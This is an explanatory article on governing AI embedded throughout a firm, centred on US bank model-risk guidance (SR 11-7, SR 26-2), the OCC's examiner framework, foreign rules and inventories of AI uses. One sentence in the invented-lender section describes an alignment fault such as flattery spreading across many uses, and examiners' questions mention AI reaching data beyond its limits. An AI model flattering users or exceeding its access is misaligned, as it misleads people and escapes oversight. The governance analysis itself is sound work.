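# Governing AI that is embedded throughout an organization

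## What model governance is and what changes when AI is used throughout a firm

Model governance is the set of rules, records and duties a firm uses to control the models it relies on. Banks have developed it furthest, under the name model risk management, and US bank supervisors have published formal guidance on it since 2011. The practice developed around single systems that a firm built or bought, tested, and used for one task under a named manager. General AI systems fit that pattern badly. The same system can draft a letter, summarize a contract or write code, so staff use it for many tasks at once, often without a planned project. The result is embedded AI, meaning AI spread across many tasks, suppliers' products and staff habits, with no single system to test or switch off.

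### Models and the losses they cause

In banking, a model is a calculation that turns data into an estimate. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) limits the term to complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. A credit score is a familiar example. A lender gathers records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and missed payments, and notes who repaid. A statistical procedure then finds the weights on those facts that best separate borrowers who repaid from those who did not. The model applies the same weights to a new applicant and estimates the probability of default, say 3%. The lender uses that estimate to decide whether to lend, refuse or charge more interest.

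Suppose the lender makes 10,000 loans of $5,000 to people whose scores all indicate a 3% chance of default, and sets its interest rate to cover 300 defaults. The people who built the score used records from years of low unemployment. The economy then weakens, and 5% of the borrowers default. If the lender loses $3,000 on each default, the 200 extra defaults cost it $600,000. If the score overestimates risk instead, the error is harder to see, because the lender turns away people who would have repaid, and their repayments never appear in its accounts.

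People can also misapply a sound model, and the Federal Reserve points out that this carries high risk even when the model's outputs are accurate. The same lender might start applying its personal credit score to small companies, although an owner's history of card payments may reveal little about whether the company will survive. General AI systems have no fixed application, so misuse is at least as serious a worry as error.

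### The governance cycle and the people who run it

The bank governs a model throughout its working life. It first records the model in an inventory, which lists each model's owner, purpose, risk and dependencies. It then ranks the model by how much money depends on it, how complex it is and how doubtful its assumptions are. A score used to make decisions across a whole loan book ranks high, while a forecast of call-centre traffic ranks low.

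The next step is validation, the critical testing of whether a model works as expected for its purpose, and where it does not. For a credit score, validators examine the design and the data behind it, then compare its predictions with what happened. For example, they check whether about 3% of the borrowers given a 3% chance of default did default. They also note where the model is weak, such as for applicants who have never borrowed before. Someone with authority then approves the model, perhaps with a cap on loan size. Once the model is running, the bank monitors it, because its predictions become less accurate as applicants and economic conditions change. Eventually the bank retires the model, which means switching it off, making sure no other system still uses its output, and keeping the records.

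Three groups share this work. The business owner, for instance the head of lending, profits from the model and answers for its results. An independent risk function sets the standards and validates the model. Internal audit checks whether the owner and the risk function did their jobs, generally without testing the model again. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* recommends the same division between owner and risk function for AI: the business owns each application and its risks, from design to incident handling, while the risk function validates and challenges the applications and keeps the inventory.

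Banks separate the people who validate a model from those who use it because the head of lending wants to keep the model running. Supervisors look for "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who are independent and influential enough to get a model changed. A validator's expertise is therefore not enough if the head of lending can ignore their criticism.

### Upstream models, agents and four routes into a firm

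Most of the AI now spreading through firms is built on an upstream model, a general AI model on which many uses in a firm depend. An outside company, called the provider, usually runs it. The upstream model is typically a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text and produces text in reply to written instructions. The firm's software sends the provider an instruction together with, say, a customer's email, and gets back a summary or a draft answer. The firm can use the same model for a different job by changing the instruction.

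That is why a firm's uses of AI multiply. A use is one task in one workflow for which the firm relies on AI. Building a second credit score requires fresh data and months of statistical work, while adding a second use of an upstream model may require only one new paragraph of instructions. The trade publication Risk.net reports in *Risk Management* that banks must now manage the risks of "hundreds if not thousands of new applications" of language models.

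An upstream model can also drive an agent, an AI system that not only produces text but also takes actions, such as sending messages or changing records. Software gives the model a goal and a list of permitted actions. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done. When a borrower misses a payment, for example, a drafting tool produces a letter for an employee to check, whereas an agent might look up the account, move the payment date and send the letter.

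The firm decides how much an agent may do alone, and so far financial firms have been cautious. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey by two UK regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 105 firms that answered the full set of questions, 80% had deployed agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Most of those agents support human decisions. About 46% of firms had agents that act within preset rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

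AI gets into a firm's work by four routes. The closest to the old pattern is the in-house tool, which the firm's engineers build to call an upstream model, for example to sort incoming complaints. Such a tool has a project, a budget and a launch. A second route is through a vendor, meaning a company that sells software with an upstream model inside it. The firm may have bought the software years before the vendor added the AI. Firms rely on outside suppliers more where the stakes are high. DIGIT reports that third-party systems made up 39% of all AI systems in the UK survey, but 53% of those that firms classed as highly material.

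With a licensed office assistant, by contrast, the firm buys a general AI tool that sits inside its email, documents and spreadsheets, and each employee decides how to use it. For *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) asked US businesses how their workers use generative AI, which produces text or images. Writing and editing was the most common use, at 85%, compared with 50% for searching for information or technical help and 47% for document analysis. The last route is the employee's own account with a public AI service. Using AI for work without the firm's approval or knowledge is called shadow AI. The same paper's abstract reports that workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it.

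Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. In the UK survey, 86% of 196 financial firms used it. Among US businesses of all kinds, 24.6% did in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Census Bureau data charted in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by the consultancy Kent Applied. Size explains part of the gap, because most US firms are very small. For those with at least 250 employees, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated an average of 40.7% over the six latest surveys in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Adoption also doesn't necessarily mean heavy use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, in which 69% of firms were actively using AI but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it.

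Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then switched to "in any business function" because the older question left out simple tasks like drafting emails (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). By Willison's figures, the share of the largest firms answering yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% by February 2026. Some of that rise is real growth in AI use, but nobody can say how much. A firm that counts its own AI faces the same problem, because an inventory that covers only models in products will miss AI used for tasks like drafting emails.

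### Five assumptions that embedded AI breaks

The governance cycle assumes that a model is a bounded system with a known purpose, a stable version, an owner and a moment of deployment. A credit-scoring model mostly meets these conditions.

A model that scores loan applicants has a clear boundary. Facts about the applicant go in, a number comes out, and everything in between is the model. McKinsey observes that many AI products instead combine data feeds, upstream models, instructions, fixed rules and connections to outside services. For example, a tool that answers customers' questions about repaying early might search the lender's policy documents, pass the relevant passages to an upstream model, and filter the reply for forbidden phrases. If the search turns up last year's fee schedule, the customer gets the wrong fee even though the upstream model summarized its input correctly. A validator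 who tested only the upstream model would miss the fault, but testing the whole tool would mean retesting it whenever somebody edited a policy document.

Validation also needs a purpose to test against, and an office assistant's purpose changes with each request. An underwriter, who decides on loan applications, might ask it to tidy meeting notes in the morning, then paste in an applicant's bank statements that afternoon and ask whether the income looks steady. The answer may sway a lending decision, although nobody approved the assistant for lending. For traditional models, the Federal Reserve advises further analysis before a bank extends a model beyond its original application. That advice works when an extension takes a project and a few meetings, but the underwriter extends the assistant's use by typing one sentence. McKinsey recommends governing each use separately, since one model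 can support applications with very different risks, but this requires somebody to know what the uses are.

The weights in a credit score change only when the bank changes them. A tool built on an upstream model can change when the provider replaces that model or when an employee rewords the tool's instructions. For example, validators might find in March that an email-sorting tool catches 95 of every 100 complaints. If the provider brings in a new version of the model in June, the tool might catch only 88. It would look the same on screen, but more complaints would be sorted as general enquiries. Monitoring could reveal the drop, and McKinsey argues that banks can no longer rely on one-time tests alone. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that answered the UK survey in full had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

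As more departments depend on the same AI feature, it tends to become less clear who is responsible for it. Say a vendor adds automatic call summaries to the lender's customer-records software. The IT department manages the contract, and call-centre staff make the calls. The debt-collection team reads the summaries when it decides whom to chase, and the compliance team reads them when a customer complains. If a summary omits that the customer has just lost a job, the omission may go unnoticed because each department could reasonably assume that another one checks the summaries. The way banks organize AI development adds to the difficulty. In a McKinsey survey of European banks, a central team owned development from start to finish at only 25%, while 32% left it to each business area and the rest mixed the two.

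The lack of a clear moment of deployment probably does the most harm. A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If an urgent need forces the bank to start earlier, the Federal Reserve suggests compensating by limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Both cases depend on someone deciding to start. But a vendor's update can switch on a new feature overnight, and an employee can open an account with a public chatbot, and neither event prompts a test. The launch is also when a bank makes someone write down the model's purpose, name its owner and record its version, so without one the firm may never establish any of these.

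Traditional models didn't always fit these assumptions either. Banks have long bought models whose code the vendor keeps secret, and supervisors already tell them to consider what happens when several models share data or methods. But banks could treat such cases as exceptions, because there were fewer of them and somebody usually knew about them. How many of the assumptions fail also depends on how AI enters the firm. An in-house tool normally has an owner and a launch date, and its engineers know which upstream model it calls, but when an employee uses AI through a private account, all five assumptions may fail.

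### A lender with 60 uses of AI

Consider an invented lender that makes consumer loans and relies on AI for 60 uses.

| Route | Uses | What the lender's records show |
|---|---|---|
| In-house tools that call an upstream model | 12 | Engineers have the code and the provider's bills |
| Features inside vendors' software | 18 | Purchasing has the contracts, which may not mention AI |
| The licensed office assistant | 20 | IT knows how many employees have licences, but not what they do with them |
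| Staff's own accounts | 10 | Usually nothing |

Of the 60 uses, 45 depend on one upstream model. The employees involved have little reason to notice, because products with different names and sellers can run on the same model.

The lender knows none of these totals. Its engineers could list their own tools in an afternoon, but no department can see across all the routes, and a contract or licence count does not show how many tasks depend on it. If the shared model broke down one morning, up to 45 uses could go wrong together. This would be a correlated failure, meaning failures that occur together more often than independent ones would. An alignment fault, which is a tendency of a model to pursue or favour something its developers and users did not intend, such as flattery, could appear in the same 45 uses. The risk function would learn how many uses there were only as problems were reported.

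## Deciding what must be governed: the bank rules and their gaps

Before the lender can list, rank or test its 60 uses of AI, it has to decide which of them its governance covers. For a US bank, the obvious starting point is the federal guidance on model risk, because it defines what counts as a model. That definition became narrower in April 2026 and now excludes agents and generative AI, including the large language models behind most of the lender's uses.

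### The 2011 guidance and how it became the standard

Three federal agencies oversee the safety of US banks: the Federal Reserve; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Bankers call the 2011 guidance SR 11-7, after the number on the Federal Reserve's letter.

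The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on complex models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress, and too few independent people had challenged the models. For example, a model might have treated mortgage defaults in Florida and Nevada as almost unrelated, making a pool of loans from both states look safe until house prices fell in both at once.

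SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be an expert's opinions, as long as the output was a number. The agencies expected banks to inventory every model that met this definition, have people other than its developers validate it, and review it at least once a year. According to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the old and new texts, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the 2011 version covered in detail validators' reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers.

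Although the guidance was never a regulation, examiners treated it for years as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Banks spent heavily on validation cycles and documentation to satisfy them. The definition also covered credit scores, fraud detectors and the stress tests that estimate a bank's losses in a recession, so one department could put them all through the same process.

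SR 11-7 got its weight from the way examiners used it, though its legal status caused some dispute. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that the guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, a law that lets Congress overturn agencies' rules. The act's definition of a rule is broad enough to include nonbinding statements of policy, so American Banker probably reads too much into the finding when it concludes that the guidance carried full supervisory weight whatever its label.

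Many bankers found the guidance rigid, and Orrick reports complaints that supervisors were applying it more prescriptively than its drafters intended, especially at small community banks. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

### What SR 26-2 covers

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and the Federal Reserve numbered the new guidance SR 26-2. To count as a model, a method must still produce quantitative estimates. Orrick points out that it must now also be "complex", and that the agencies dropped mathematical theories from the list of theories a model may apply. The agencies set no threshold for complexity, so a bank that prices small loans with a five-line formula must judge for itself whether the formula is a model.

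The new guidance is also aimed at larger banks. According to Orrick, it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from at least $1 billion under the old guidance. The agencies add that it may still matter to smaller banks whose models are numerous and complex.

SR 26-2 is not binding on any bank, whatever its size. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", so an examiner should not criticize a bank just because it keeps no model inventory, for example. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or to unsafe or unsound practices, such as when a bank lends recklessly because it relied on an untested credit score.

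A footnote then excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving" and which make up most of the AI now used throughout firms. The guidance still covers other AI, such as a model trained on past transactions to estimate the probability that a new payment is fraudulent. The footnote also says that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for anything the guidance does not cover, so the agencies expect banks to control their chatbots and agents but let them decide how.

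### Three uses tested against the definition

Suppose the lender is a bank with more than $30 billion in assets, so that SR 26-2 is meant for it. Its default score is clearly a model, because a statistical procedure chose the weight given to each fact about an applicant, and the output is an estimate, such as a 3% chance of default. This is true even though calculating the score only takes multiplying the facts by their weights and adding the results, which looks like the simple arithmetic that the definition excludes.

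A credit memo is a short document that sets out an applicant's finances and recommends a decision. At the lender, an upstream model drafts the memo from bank statements and an underwriter edits it. The memo is text, so it does not look like a quantitative estimate. Even if someone argued that the probabilities a language model calculates for each possible next word are estimates of a sort, the footnote would still exclude the drafting tool, because it excludes generative AI whatever form its output takes. The exclusion would apply even if the underwriter asked the tool for the applicant's chance of default, although the tool would then be doing the same job as the credit score with far less testing.

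The boundary is harder to apply when a tool the guidance excludes feeds a model it covers. Suppose the upstream model also reads each applicant's monthly income from bank statements, and the credit score uses that figure. If it reads $5,400 as $4,500, the score will be wrong even if the credit model was carefully validated. The Federal Reserve counts input quality as part of a model's risk, so whoever validates the score has a reason to check the reading step, even though the guidance doesn't cover the reading tool itself. Auditors already trace such chains from generative tools through credit models to the reserves banks set aside for expected loan losses, according to American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026).

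The lender also has an agent that deals with missed payments and can refund a late fee or move money between a customer's accounts. If an upstream model drives the agent, the footnote excludes it. If the agent instead follows fixed rules, such as refunding any late fee under $40 for a customer who has never missed a payment before, the definition excludes it as a deterministic rule-based process. Either way, SR 26-2 leaves out the only one of the three uses that can lose money before anyone has looked at its output. The agencies advise banks to weigh how much depends on a model, but only once something has qualified as a complex quantitative method.

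### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence*, published on 4 November 2026 as a framework for examiners of national banks, fills part of this gap. The title may mislead readers who associate the term with machines that surpass human intelligence. An executive order of autumn 2026 changed the government's term for artificial intelligence to "Super Intelligence", or SI, and the OCC adopted it, so SI includes, for example, a tool that sorts complaint emails.

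The framework covers AI in a bank's ordinary business, including credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. In a footnote, the OCC presents it as a counterpart to the April guidance, which covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic AI. The framework has sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit, along with a sample method for ranking risk and a glossary. The OCC expects to update it regularly. The agency also discloses that it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

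Under the OCC's main principle, a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions, which could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The lender's $40 refund agent could therefore be high on an examiner's list, even though SR 26-2 excludes it.

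The framework contains no enforceable standards, and *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess their own AI against it. But banks typically comply closely with such guidance, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026). The history of SR 11-7 makes this plausible. A bank that knows its examiner has a list of sixteen topics will probably prepare something to say about each. Banks that answer to other supervisors have less reason to do so.

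### Assessing risk in aggregate

For a firm with embedded AI, the most important difference between the two documents is how they treat aggregate risk, the combined risk from many models or uses. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that sound practice includes assessing model risk both individually and in aggregate. They mention dependencies among models, shared assumptions, data or methods, and anything else that could harm several models at once. The OCC writes that its framework may help link AI risk to a bank's wider risk management, "while not inferring any requirement to aggregate SI risk".

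If the lender has five statistical models that all learned from the same records of past borrowers, the supervisors consider it sound practice to ask what would happen if flaws in those records affected all five. The lender's 45 uses of a single upstream model share more than data, because they all depend on the same system with the same weaknesses, yet the OCC implies no requirement to add up their risk.

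The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because AI changes risks that banks already measure, such as credit, compliance and operational risk. This makes some sense, since a separate AI total might count the same loss twice, once as a bad loan and again as an AI failure.

However, dividing the risk by category can hide a common cause. Suppose that 15 of the 45 uses affect credit, 12 affect compliance and 18 affect daily operations. A new version of the upstream model starts leaving out figures from long documents. Underwriters notice that some credit memos are thin, the compliance team finds gaps in its complaint summaries, and the purchasing department gets a few contract values wrong. Each team records a modest problem in its own category. Unless the lender compares problems across categories, it may take weeks for anyone to connect them.

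In practice the two documents may differ less than their wording suggests, because neither binds a bank. The November framework also gives examiners some room to ask about shared dependence, such as 45 uses on one model. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), interdependencies are among the factors that could affect how a bank classifies a use, and a bank's internal reports may cover concentrations.

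### Where other regulators draw the line

Regulators outside the US federal system differ on what must be governed. A rule can apply to the model, to its use, or to the whole system that combines the model with data feeds, instructions and other software.

Canada's Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect in May 2027 and applies to insurers as well as banks. Like SR 26-2, it governs models, but it defines a model much more broadly, as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques that processes input data to generate results. The definition expressly includes AI and machine learning, and the results need not be numbers. The lender's memo-drafting tool would therefore be a model under E-23 but not under SR 26-2.

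The UK's equivalent is SS1/23, which the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied since May 2024. It is aimed at banks that have permission to calculate their required capital with their own models. SS1/23 also makes the model the unit of governance, and a model's output can be qualitative or numerical. It asks banks to consider applying parts of their model governance to complex rule-based methods that are not models but materially affect decisions. A large set of rules for moving customers' money might qualify, but a single rule about $40 fees would not.

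In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore put out draft guidelines for consultation that cover AI itself, including generative AI and agents. Firms therefore don't have to decide whether a memo is a quantitative estimate. The authority asks financial firms to identify where they use AI and to judge each use, system or model by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The drawback is that two departments may count the same AI differently, one as a single system and the other as a dozen uses.

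Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September. Pape's description leaves unclear whether the tiers apply to models, uses or whole systems. The distinction matters to small banks, which make up most of the state agencies' caseload and mostly fall below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2. These banks tend to buy AI inside vendors' software, and they may know what a product does without knowing which model it contains.

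| Rule | What it attaches to | Covers the drafted credit memo? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | A model that produces quantitative estimates | No | Nonbinding guidance, April 2026 |
| OCC framework | The use, with controls on the system or agent | Yes | Resource for examiners, November 2026 |
| Canada, E-23 | A model with any kind of result | Yes | Takes effect in May 2027 |
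| UK, SS1/23 | A model with quantitative or qualitative output | Yes | Effective since May 2024 |
| Singapore, draft guidelines | AI, as a use, system or model | Yes | Consultation opened in November 2025 |

### Arguments over the exclusion

Defenders of the footnote in SR 26-2 argue that the old framework did not fit generative AI. American Banker's article on regulatory silence makes this case. A bank can validate a credit model before using it because the model's behaviour is knowable in advance, but the article calls this "nearly impossible" for tools whose versions and purposes keep changing. It adds that not using AI is also risky, because attackers don't wait for banks to finish validation. A bank that holds back defensive AI until it has passed tests designed for loan-loss models may be less safe.

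American Banker's more critical article accepts that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit, but objects that they put nothing in its place. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner, an independent validator and limits on acceptable performance. When several agents work on one process, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, and SR 26-2 does not specify who is responsible for an error passed on this way. The article also warns that banks may mistake paperwork for control. It argues that a policy against unapproved tools is only an instruction until the bank can prove that staff follow it.

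Politicians and officials are divided too. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). By contrast, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, favours a lighter touch for low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

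The phrase "nothing in its place" is slightly too strong, because banks' other legal duties still apply. A lender that turns down an applicant, for example, must give its reasons no matter what drafted the memo. In February 2026 the Treasury Department published a glossary of AI terms and a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in financial services. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) describes them as the first of six planned resources. The banking agencies are also rewriting their guidance on outside suppliers, which would presumably cover the providers of upstream models. They proposed a new version in September, but it was not final by mid-November, when they extended the comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

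In April the OCC announced that the three agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information on model risk management and on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Regulators use such requests to gather comments before they write anything firmer. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued the request.

The defenders have the better argument about testing before use, but much of SR 26-2 does not concern such testing. A bank can name a responsible person, write down a purpose, monitor results and look for shared dependencies even if the underlying model changes every month. The agencies could have kept those practices for generative AI and set aside only the parts that did not fit. The November framework suggests this was feasible. As Morrison Foerster summarizes it, certain principles of model risk management may still be instructive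 for AI, and banks may adapt how often and how independently they apply them.

### What examiners were asking by October 2026

Examiners began asking banks about AI before there was a settled definition. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had started raising the subject during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). They asked whether AI systems could reach or infer data beyond their authorized limits, and whether the bank could shut the systems down. They also asked about contingency plans for AI failures, and whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's standards for governance and security. The stated purpose was only to understand how banks were using the technology.

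By October, three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks more pointed questions about advanced AI models, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Examiners asked whether banks used technology developed in China, whether they used agents to defend against cyberattacks, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Reuters attributed all of this to unnamed sources, so the exact wording of the questions is unknown.

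A bank that had listed only what SR 26-2 calls a model could answer very few of these questions. For example, to find out whether it relies on Chinese technology, the lender would have to learn which upstream model is inside each of the 18 AI features in its vendors' software. Before promising that it could shut a system down, it would need to know which tasks would stop. The examiners asked about suppliers, access to data and the power to act, and cared little whether a tool's output was a quantitative estimate. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have tools to make sure such systems operate safely, even without formal rules. Those tools work only if the bank can describe the AI systems it has.

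### Model, use or agent

SR 26-2 does not specify how to count what it excludes, so the lender must choose a unit. Counting models gives a short list. The 45 uses that share an upstream model become one entry, which makes their dependence on it obvious and lets the lender gather the technical evidence about it in one place. But that entry shows little about what people do with the model. The list does not distinguish tidying meeting notes from judging an applicant's income, and it omits the rules-based refund agent.

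Counting uses makes the consequences easier to assess, because each entry describes a task and someone can work out what happens if it goes wrong. The OCC leans this way, as does McKinsey's advice to govern each application separately. But the list is much longer, and it is unclear what counts as a single use. An office assistant could account for one use or several hundred, depending on how finely the lender divides the work. A list of uses also doesn't show which ones depend on the same upstream model unless each entry names it.

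The lender could also concentrate on agents, since an agent can do damage before a person steps in. Each entry would then record what the agent may read, change or spend. This is a sensible way to set permissions, but it leaves out every tool that only produces text. A misleading credit memo, for example, can lead an underwriter to approve a $20,000 loan.

What an organization lists affects which changes it can see. Suppose the provider releases a new version of the upstream model that tends to overstate applicants' incomes. A list of models would show that the model changed but not that credit memos are at risk. A list of uses would include the memos but might not link them to the new version, and a list of agents would show nothing. Now suppose an engineer raises the payments agent's limit from $40 refunds to $4,000 transfers. Only the list of agents would show this change, because the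 model is the same and the task is still "handle missed payments".

The most practical basic unit is probably the individual use, recorded with the upstream model it depends on and the permissions of any agent involved. The lender could then trace both events to the tasks they affect, but only if someone had reported those tasks.

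## Listing every use of AI and estimating what the list misses

Banks already keep inventories of their statistical models. According to the Federal Reserve, an effective inventory holds enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all the models together. The combined risk is harder to understand with embedded AI, because it depends on how uses connect to one another and to the outside companies that supply them. A firm also has to find its uses of AI before it can record them, and it needs a rough estimate of how many it has missed.

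### What an entry records

An entry for a credit-scoring model can be short, because the bank has the model and can look up whatever the entry leaves out. An entry for an upstream model needs more detail, because the bank has little more than a contract and an instruction.

Under the OCC's November framework, as Morrison Foerster summarizes it, a bank may document what a system is designed to do and not to do, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may access, what actions it may take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The inventory may link these limits to the system's owner, origin, and degree of autonomy, and to the plans for monitoring it and operating without it.

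Here is how the invented lender might record the tool that reads applicants' incomes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Read monthly income from applicants' bank statements |
| Owner | Head of underwriting |
| Purpose and limits | Supplies one income figure per applicant. Not for business accounts, and not for judging whether income is steady |
| Upstream model and version | The shared model, June 2026 version |
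| Vendor chain | Document-software vendor, then the vendor's cloud host, then the provider |
| Data | Bank statements, including names, account numbers and spending |
| Permissions | May read uploaded statements and fill in one field of the loan file |
| Output feeds | The credit score and the credit memo |
| Fallback | Staff type in the figure by hand, at up to 40 applications a day |
| Last confirmed | 2 November 2026, by the owner |

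The fallback includes the number of applications staff can process by hand because "staff do it by hand" may not be a real plan. If staff can process 40 applications a day and the lender receives 300, the other 260 will wait. The vendor chain goes beyond the company that sends the invoice because firms often ask only their direct vendors about AI and never learn who supplies the underlying model, as Compliance Week points out.

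It can be unclear whether several uses of one tool should share an inventory entry. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a tool that selected tax returns for research audits. Two other units then began using it to choose which taxpayers to audit for suspected noncompliance, and the IRS kept all three applications in one entry. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS inventory by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), argued for separate entries because each application affects different taxpayers and may carry different risks. IRS officials disagreed because all three had a similar goal.

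The GAO's position seems right for a firm that wants to know who could be harmed. The lender could open a new entry whenever the owner, the people affected or the destination of the output changes. Fifty employees who tidy meeting notes with the AI office assistant would then share one entry, but an underwriter who asks it to judge an applicant's income would need another.

### From a flat list to a dependency graph

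Suppose the provider announces that the June version of the shared model sometimes misreads numbers in tables. The lender could sort its inventory by upstream model to find every use listed under that version. This would turn up the income reader but miss the credit score that relies on its figures, because the lender built the score itself.

A dependency graph solves this problem. It is a map in which each provider, upstream model, vendor product, use and ordinary model is a point, with an arrow from each point to whatever depends on it. One path through the lender's graph runs:

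upstream model → document software → income reader → credit score → loan decisions → loan-loss reserves

To learn what fails if the model is wrong, the lender starts at the model, follows every arrow and lists each point it reaches. It can also work backwards from a decision, which might reveal that an identity check and a fraud check, bought from different vendors to back each other up, rely on the same upstream model.

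A wrong model affects the graph differently from an unavailable one. If the model stops working, the income reader stops too, but staff type in the figures as a fallback and the credit score still uses correct data. If the model is wrong, nothing stops, so nobody uses the fallback and the errors can reach the reserves.

The graph's accuracy depends on its arrows, and vendors don't always disclose which model they use. The lender should mark such entries "unknown" instead of leaving them blank. Suppose it has listed ten features, each from a different vendor. Six vendors name the shared model, one names another model, and three don't answer. Between six and nine of the features then depend on the shared model. A search that ignored the unknowns would report six and make the lender too confident in that number.

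Each use on the list also needs a permanent identifier, because staff rename things. US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but some uses have no permanent identifier. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) had to match uses by agency and name to follow them from the 2024 inventories to those for 2025. It matched just over 1,000 of the more than 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventories.

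### Ways of finding uses

The lender has to combine several searches, because each one misses something.

| Search | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing records | Products and services the firm pays for | AI that the contract does not mention, and free tools |
| Software settings | AI features that are switched on, and for whom | What employees do with them |
| Network logs | Traffic from the firm's computers to known AI services | Calls from vendors' own servers, and personal phones |
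| Code search | In-house programs that call an upstream model | Vendors' code |
| Interviews | Tasks, and who relies on the results | Uses that people forget, hide or do not recognize as AI |
| Vendor questionnaires | Models inside products, if the vendor discloses them | Anything that changes after the reply |

Purchasing records can miss uses of AI, even though they look like the easiest place to start. The IRS, for example, used a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, and officials told the GAO they had not known that the service used AI. Purchasing staff explained that a search for "AI" can miss such contracts because a contract describes the result the agency wants, not the technology that produces it. An official who had tested keyword searches still thought they were feasible. The IRS also had contract-management software, listed in the AI inventory, with an AI feature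 for searching the full text of contracts. But as of May 2025, the purchasing office had no plans to review existing contracts for AI.

Network logs have a different gap, in that they usually miss calls to a model from a vendor's software. When the lender's engineers call an upstream model, the request leaves the lender's network and appears in its logs. But when a vendor's software calls the same model, the request usually goes from the vendor's servers to the provider, and the lender's logs show only an ordinary connection to the vendor.

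Questionnaires can find uses of AI that the list misses, if the firm asks the right people. AFME, a banking trade body, points out in *Building AI for the Financial Sector* that banks must also assess the AI that suppliers use in their own work, as when a law firm drafts documents with it. AFME also complains of "AI washing", in which a vendor exaggerates its use of AI to boost sales and the bank then has to carry out a full risk assessment for very little.

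### AI that vendors add to approved software

AI is hardest to find when a vendor adds it to software that the lender approved long ago. The law firm Marks & Clerk gives the example of a note-taking app that starts sending transcripts to an outside language model to produce task lists. The vendor may mention the change only in a line of its release notes. The lender's purchasing department wouldn't notice, because the update doesn't require a new purchase.

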